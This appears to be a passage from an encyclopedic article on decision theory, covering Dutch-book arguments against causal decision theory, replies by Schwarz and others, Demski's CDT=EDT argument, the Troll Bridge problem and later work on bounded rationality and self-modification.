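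Demski's argument is more general than Oesterheld and Conitzer's, which targets CDT in the narrower sense and needs a predictor. But theirs does not have to assume that the buyer is unsure what he will do. If he is sure that he will take the first box, CDT recommends the second, and if he is sure that he will buy nothing, it recommends buying. Their result also does not require an agent to be able to sell a contract in the middle of an exploratory action.

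### Ways out for the buyer

A causal decision theorist might deny that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller needs only a slight edge over guessing. If she correctly predicts the buyer's choice of box with probability 1/2 + ε, she profits by putting any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box. With 55% accuracy, the sum can be anything between $2 and about $2.22. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program whose code the seller knew, its choice would be completely predictable.

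The buyer could choose by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin to the better of the two boxes, so a CDT agent is free to ignore it. The seller can also watch for coin-tossing and empty both boxes if she sees it. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT would advise against it, and the seller could again predict the buyer's choice.

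Some philosophers modify CDT by requiring that an option be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent believes it will choose it. No option in the Adversarial Offer passes this test if the buyer can't randomise. Another modification has the agent follow the plan it would have committed to at the start. This agent refuses to pay on Monday, but it still buys a box when it faces the Adversarial Offer alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer were more hopeful about an agent that uses several probability distributions and judges each option by whichever makes it look worst. It would buy nothing in the Adversarial Offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

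A defender can also say that CDT is already known to be dynamically inconsistent, so one more example changes little. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box before a predictor scans its brain, but after the scan it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such a change of mind can be reasonable, because the scan ends the agent's influence over the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, yet the buyer evaluates Tuesday's choice differently once it becomes his current choice.

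Demski gave a similar answer, arguing that EDT is dynamically consistent whenever the payoff depends only on what the agent actually does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. In such problems, an action affects only the course of events in which the agent takes it. Its contribution to the agent's earlier expected utility is its value at the time of choice multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice, so the earlier and later selves agree on which action is best. Newcomb's original problem meets this condition, but the version with two transparent boxes doesn't, because the prediction may be about what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

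### Schwarz's defence

Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends CDT, thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer chose a poor version of it. Their buyer evaluates the boxes using the beliefs he had before deliberating. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz requires an option to look best at the time of choice, when the agent has taken its own decision into account. Under this rule, the buyer can't settle on buying nothing, and he can't settle on either box because the other immediately looks better, so he should remain undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

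If the predictor can foresee what the buyer will do, neither choosing nor remaining undecided is stable. Schwarz finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, but he can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here. On that view, paying $0.20 on Monday is a reasonable precaution for a buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday. CDT then doesn't recommend the loss, but it also gives the agent no advice. The same happens in Demski's version of Death in Damascus, where indecision is no more stable than choosing either city.

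Under Schwarz's version of CDT, the agent in the Newcomb example will not buy contract B because it knows what it will do. Taking both boxes is the only choice that still looks best after reflection, so once the agent has finished deliberating, it gives one-boxing zero probability.

Schwarz used the same approach against an earlier Dutch book from Arif Ahmed's 2014 defence of EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In it, an agent may press a button. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to press, pressing costs $1, and otherwise pressing pays $1. Before learning the outcome, the agent may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Since the agent trusts the predictor, it will take the bet.

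| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

If an agent thinks the predictor more likely than not expected it to press, it will prefer the first row and lose $0.50 for certain. The construction closely resembles Demski's first Dutch book, since both use a causal valuation during the act and an evidential one just afterwards.

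Schwarz argues in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the agent's initial opinion about the prediction should change as it deliberates. If it decides not to press, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and it expects to gain $0.50. Deciding to press also appears stable, but it is worth less. A version of CDT that selects the best stable choice therefore avoids the loss, while one that permits any stable choice may not. Schwarz suggests that even the permissive version might avoid it. An agent that is sure it will press might think that, if it didn't, it would still believe the predictor had expected it to press, and would refuse the bet. It would then get $0 instead of losing $0.50, so pressing would not be stable.

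### Losses that may not show irrationality

One can also defend CDT by accepting the loss and denying that it shows a fault. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008) describes a game in which two identical CDT agents each have a box. A fair coin decides whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. An agent that opens a full box keeps the money, but each empty box opened costs each agent $40. Opening is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both open. If each has also paid $65 for a bet that returns $140 when the boxes are empty, each ends up $5 poorer whichever way the coin falls.

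Schwarz argues that neither agent is irrational, because each is unlucky to be paired with someone who opens the box. Given that pairing, refusing to open would have meant an expected loss of $15. This defence is hard to apply to contract B in its basic form or to Monday's offer, where a single agent could keep its money by declining. Schwarz applied the defence to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, cannot remember any earlier waking, and must say how likely heads is. The usual answers are a half and a third. According to *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), a CDT agent can be Dutch-booked on either answer, because CDT lets the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence its choice. Christiano had earlier made much the same objection.

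Conitzer showed in 2015 that EDT agents can also be Dutch-booked, in a variant of Sleeping Beauty. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows more generally that, under the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar defect. This weakens any argument that relies on dynamic inconsistency alone.

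Comparisons of average winnings are also unreliable. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees a coin toss and announces "up" or "down", and an opponent who has predicted the player's strategy tries to guess how the coin landed. EDT recommends a strategy that reveals the result and earns 42 on average, while one version of CDT recommends a strategy that conceals it and earns 127. Reducing one prize from 400 to below 60 makes EDT the better earner without changing either theory's advice. But the EDT player and the CDT player both gain from this game, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer object that the buyer pays when he could have kept his money.

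### A sure loss when the expectations agree

Schwarz had more difficulty with a case by Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a bill for $100 in the box before it. If the agent expects to keep its box, it expects $100 in the next one, so exchanging looks $40 better after the $60 fee. If it expects to exchange, it expects the bill in its present box and nothing in the next one, so exchanging still looks $40 better. CDT therefore always recommends paying. If the predictor is infallible, the CDT agent is certain to lose $60, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even.

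In a comment on his post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz told Gallow that the case was "still worrying". He later argued that it resembles Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives CDT agents worse boxes than EDT agents.

The case also shows that an agent can satisfy Demski's thesis that CDT=EDT and still lose. When the agent is certain that it will exchange, the causal and evidential values of exchanging are both −$60. The two values differ only for keeping the box, and the thesis doesn't constrain the value of an action with zero probability. If the agent gave keeping the box even a small probability, the thesis would require it to value keeping at the conditional expectation of $0, and it would no longer pay to exchange.

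## From a betting argument to a theory of counterfactuals (2019–2021 and after)

Demski doubted his conclusion from the Dutch book early on. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, posted in January 2019, the same month as the first construction, he pointed out that it is an argument from dynamic consistency, since the agent's earlier self buys a bet that its later self will undo. But EDT agents also make choices that their earlier selves would have wanted to prevent, and he could not see why the one inconsistency that CDT has and EDT lacks should decide between the two theories. If dynamic consistency is the standard, the argument seems to favour updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent chooses the policy that looks best under its prior, before taking any observation into account.

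### Actions and policies

Counterfactual mugging is the usual example of EDT's inconsistency. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give it these payoffs. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses $10, so EDT and CDT agents both refuse, but a UDT agent pays.

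In January 2019 Demski was more troubled by a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box holds $100. Omega puts $1,000 in the large one only if a perfect simulation of the agent, shown a full large box, leaves the small box alone. An agent that sees the large box full can infer that it will take only the large box, so it must assign probability zero to taking both. The conditional expectation of taking both is then undefined, and the Dutch book argument doesn't apply. Worse, some exploration rules make an agent avoid any action it is nearly certain it will take, and such a rule would make this agent take both boxes.

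Demski thought the agent should instead allow that it might be the simulation. Jessica Taylor had shown that a CDT agent uncertain in this way about where it is can behave like a UDT agent, and Oesterheld had found a similar result for EDT, using a different rule for the uncertainty. Demski titled the post *CDT=EDT=UDT* because of these results. Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, objected that the three theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's separate choices and so are not equivalent. Demski accepted the correction. He later added a note to the post withdrawing his endorsement of its direction, though he still stood by most of its observations.

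His 2020 reply to critics of the revised argument also answers this original doubt by pointing out that EDT is dynamically consistent wherever payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Transparent Newcomb, counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker don't meet that condition. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he foresees that the traveller will pay once safe. There is therefore a reason to single out CDT's inconsistency in Newcomb's problem, since an agent can avoid it and still update on what it sees.

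A causal decision theorist could answer by defining dynamic consistency differently: an agent is consistent if its earlier self would not want to change its later self's choice while leaving everything else the same. By this measure CDT is consistent in Newcomb's problem, because making the later self take one box would not change the prediction. Demski found the measure less useful, since the same agent would commit itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the prediction was made.

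### The cost for timeless decision theory

Demski called CDT=EDT almost the most boring possible answer to the question of how counterfactuals work. It specifies what the counterfactuals are but leaves the hard problems to a separate theory of how to use them, for which he expected to need UDT or something more exotic. His argument is awkward for timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky designed partly to get Newcomb's problem right, because it applies to the logical counterfactuals that TDT uses. A TDT agent supposes that its decision procedure had a different output and that the prediction changed as a result.

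Suppose a TDT agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of one-boxing, and the predictor knows only that figure about the choice. The predictor expects one-boxing and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The money is there whatever the agent does, so edt(two-box) is $1,001,000. If the agent values two-boxing at $1,000, because a different output would have meant a different prediction, then contract B on two-boxing is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000 to it beforehand and nothing at the moment of choice. To avoid this Dutch book, the agent must value two-boxing at $1,001,000, but then it will take both boxes, and a predictor who knows that it will do so will leave the opaque box empty.

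Demski admitted that whenever the predictor is good but knows less than the agent does about what the agent will choose, TDT must either two-box or be exploitable. He called the result unfortunate.

### Troll Bridge

Demski had two reasons to keep counterfactuals rather than simply use EDT, even if the two expectations should always agree. First, his arguments cover only actions with positive probability, and counterfactuals can still have values for actions with zero probability, where conditional expectations are undefined. Second, he thought that EDT fails a problem due to Sam Eisenstat, which Demski described in his 2019 post *Troll Bridge*.

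An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth +10, or stay on its own side, which is worth 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the version Demski uses against EDT, the agent is certain of whatever it can prove, and normally takes the action with the higher conditional expectation. Since it cannot condition on an action with probability zero, it also follows a "chicken rule" of immediately taking any action it is certain it will not take. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent is certain only of what it can prove, this will happen only if its logic is inconsistent, because it must have proved that it would not cross and then crossed.

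The agent can now reason as follows.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. Crossing looked worse than staying, so only the chicken rule can have made me cross.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.

The last step uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, so it does not cross.

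An agent that thought its logic might well be inconsistent could reasonably stay off the bridge, but this agent refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it thinks inconsistency is. Shrinking the loss from 10 to a millionth makes no difference, because the agent is sure that crossing would lead to the worst outcome. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that learns by logical induction could stop crossing when it finds the proof, even after crossing many times and collecting 10 each time.

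One commenter thought the reasoning sane, because crossing would mean that the agent had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski granted that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compared the problem to chess, where a player has to judge a move by working out what follows from it, without first assuming that only a lunatic would play it. He came to think of Troll Bridge as the real smoking lesion, a case where the agent avoids a harmless act because the act would be a symptom of something wrong with the agent.

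An agent whose counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones can still cross, provided it doesn't compute the counterfactual ones from the conditional ones. Suppose both are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and the agent chooses by the counterfactual values. If the agent had proved that crossing leads to −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. It would then cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 3 of the proof therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Since there is no proof that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation can remain at +10 too. The two values differ only under a supposition that is never realised, so no bookie can trade on the difference.

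When asked whether the troll could punish an agent for being disposed to let the two values differ, Demski replied that such a troll would blow up the bridge under anyone who did not decide by EDT. Since EDT agents do not cross, nobody could cross safely, and refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake that needed explaining.

### Permissive and restrictive counterfactuals

The example shows that an agent can have matching values and cross safely. It does not explain why an agent's counterfactuals should match its conditionals if the agent does not compute one from the other. Demski took up this question in April 2021 in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the last post in his *CDT=EDT?* sequence.

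Demski started from a view he had learned from Eisenstat. Under probability theory, a person's beliefs must meet a few conditions of coherence, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but are otherwise up to the individual. Demski proposed to treat counterfactuals the same way, as subjective beliefs under coherence constraints, instead of looking for the one true procedure for computing them.

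In the weakest such theory, which Demski called permissive CDT, almost any counterfactual belief is rational. Its main axiom is that B and C(A|B), which means "if B were the case, A would be", together imply A. An agent can therefore test its counterfactual beliefs about an action by taking that action. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let an agent two-box in Newcomb's problem. The agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by exploring. Demski did not want to force exploration, because an agent that must eventually try every action will eventually press a button that destroys the world.

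Demski rejected the permissive theory because of the Dutch book, and says that Eisenstat, who had favoured something like it, came to agree. He also rejected what he called the inferential theory, because it gives the wrong answer at Troll Bridge. This theory, which underlies EDT, treats supposing an action as the same as adding it to one's knowledge. Demski wanted restrictive CDT, with constraints strong enough that the counterfactuals an agent eventually learns approach its conditional expectations. But a proof that crossing is bad must not by itself lower the counterfactual value of crossing.

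### Learning in a repeated Newcomb problem

Demski compared the theories in a Newcomb problem that an agent faces repeatedly, with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and $10 or nothing in the big one. He used logical induction, where beliefs are prices in a market and traders who bet well gain influence over those prices. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. Under a "physical" hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p. Under a "logical" hypothesis, they are worth 10 and 1. When the agent is sure what it will do, both hypotheses give the same value for that action, so the outcome does little to show which is right. When the agent is unsure, the values differ sharply, and the logical hypothesis is right about whichever action the agent takes. One would expect the trader who bets on the logical hypothesis to win.

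Under the permissive theory, it does not. Suppose p is 1/2 and the physical hypothesis sets the prices. The logical trader buys a contract on the payoff of one-boxing, which it values above the market price, and sells one on the payoff of two-boxing, which it values below the market price.

| | Before the choice | After the agent one-boxes | After the agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the one-boxing payoff | $5 | $10 | $0 |
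| Price of the two-boxing payoff | $6 | $11 | $1 |
| Logical trader's gain on one-boxing | – | +$5 | −$5 |
| Logical trader's gain on two-boxing | – | −$5 | +$5 |

The trader wins its bet on the action taken and loses the same amount on its bet on the other action. After the agent one-boxes and finds $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, and nothing will ever contradict this. If bets on the untaken action were refunded, the logical trader would gain $5 in either case and would come to dominate the market. Demski wanted this behaviour from the restrictive theory.

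Eisenstat at one point defended the permissive agent, arguing that because it one-boxes only as an experiment, it may reasonably believe that Omega rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if it one-boxed for the money. Demski agreed that an agent in such a world could not learn better, but he doubted that this justified a learning rule under which no agent could ever learn better.

Demski's most concrete proposal for the restrictive theory was a new kind of conditional bet, which is refunded if the condition turns out false. An ordinary conditional bet on crossing loses its value as soon as someone proves that crossing is bad. With the new kind, a trader could profit from such a proof only when the agent actually crossed. As he recognised, this means giving up the standard definition of conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), even where it applies. Because the value of contract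 B depends on that definition, the new bets would not protect against the bookie until their prices converged on the ordinary conditional expectations, which remains to be proved.

Demski conjectured that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations would come to agree through experiment. If the two keep disagreeing about an action, finding out which is right is valuable, so a sufficiently patient agent will keep trying the action, and its expectations will converge. This requires that the agent not fear the action is a trap, meaning one with irreversible bad consequences. Where an agent does fear traps, Demski allowed that the two expectations might differ forever. In April 2021 he offered this argument as an answer to Mennen's question about where positive action probabilities come from, since the disagreement itself gives the agent a reason to try the action. The conjecture also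 depends on a learning rule that Demski had yet to find, because the permissive agent in the table can one-box as often as it likes without correcting its view of two-boxing.

### Replies, and what remained to be proved

The most probing reply to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concerned Troll Bridge. A commenter supposed that the agent's counterfactuals come from some system X, separate from its ordinary logic, and imagined a troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X obeys the usual rules of inference and can represent its own effect on the agent's choice, the original Troll Bridge proof still works inside X. If X avoids the proof by lacking some rule, the commenter asked, why not drop that rule from the agent's ordinary logic and do without a second system?

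Demski answered that X should be very weak, because counterfactuals are allowed to violate logic. He conceded that a system with no built-in logic might come to believe in a strong logic and then fall for the proof. He also said that he was trying to allow rational agents to cross, and could not show that refusing is irrational. This falls short of a full solution, since an agent that starts with unlucky beliefs may still never cross.

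Another commenter drew on infra-Bayesianism, a learning theory for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. They thought agents could clearly learn in environments without traps, and asked what it would mean for an agent to fail by not respecting logic. Demski did not claim that such an agent would do badly, since a simple reinforcement learner that starts out optimistic about the bridge will just keep crossing. He objected that this gives no insight into how an agent that does reason logically should think about the case.

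Demski described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", apart from the mathematics. Much of that mathematics was still missing: the axioms of the restrictive theory, a working version of the refundable bet, a theorem about what the agent learns, and a proof that the agent would not want to replace its own decision theory. One commenter offered a theory of logical counterfactuals that was meant to pass most of Demski's tests, but it had no account of learning. Others asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics and got no answer.

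### Results since 2021

Demski's published formal work since then takes other routes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use counterfactual payoffs. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and observes only the reward of the option it takes. The agent considers many hypotheses, each recommending an option and promising a reward. To be rational, it must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting that hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

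This is enough to make the agent one-box against a perfect predictor. The hypothesis "take one box and get the million" proves correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must expect at least a million, and since it must not overestimate, it must actually get a million on average, which it can do only by one-boxing. By the same reasoning, an agent that can always take a guaranteed sum will average at least that sum, so nobody can keep extracting money from it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that such agents "generally side with" EDT in simple Newcomb-like problems.

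The result supports the idea behind Demski's 2018 matching-pennies example, that experience should correct an agent whose expectations are wrong in the same direction every time. But the result holds only in the limit. The agent also ignores how each choice affects later decisions, so the theory does not deal with traps. Nor does the theory explain what counterfactuals are, so it cannot confirm that they should equal conditionals.

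In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues returned to dynamic consistency and UDT. They ask when an agent would have no wish to modify its future self, a property they call tiling. Their main motive is to ensure that an AI system would not remove its own safeguards. CDT lacks this property in Newcomb's problem. For UDT they sketch several positive theorems, all using conditional expectations and no causal notions. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour, then for every policy that involves self-modification, an equally good one behaves identically without it.

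That agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee, so the paper also considers an agent that chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also has no reason to modify itself, but they have to assume that such coordination problems don't arise, that each modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is.

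They have no theorem yet for an agent with limited computing power. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be unwise to follow the policy that looked best at the outset. Demski and Martín Soto constructed a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but the 2025 paper describes it as not very good. These versions of UDT also evaluate an action by conditioning on it, as EDT does, so Troll Bridge will probably remain a problem for any of them whose prior respects logic.
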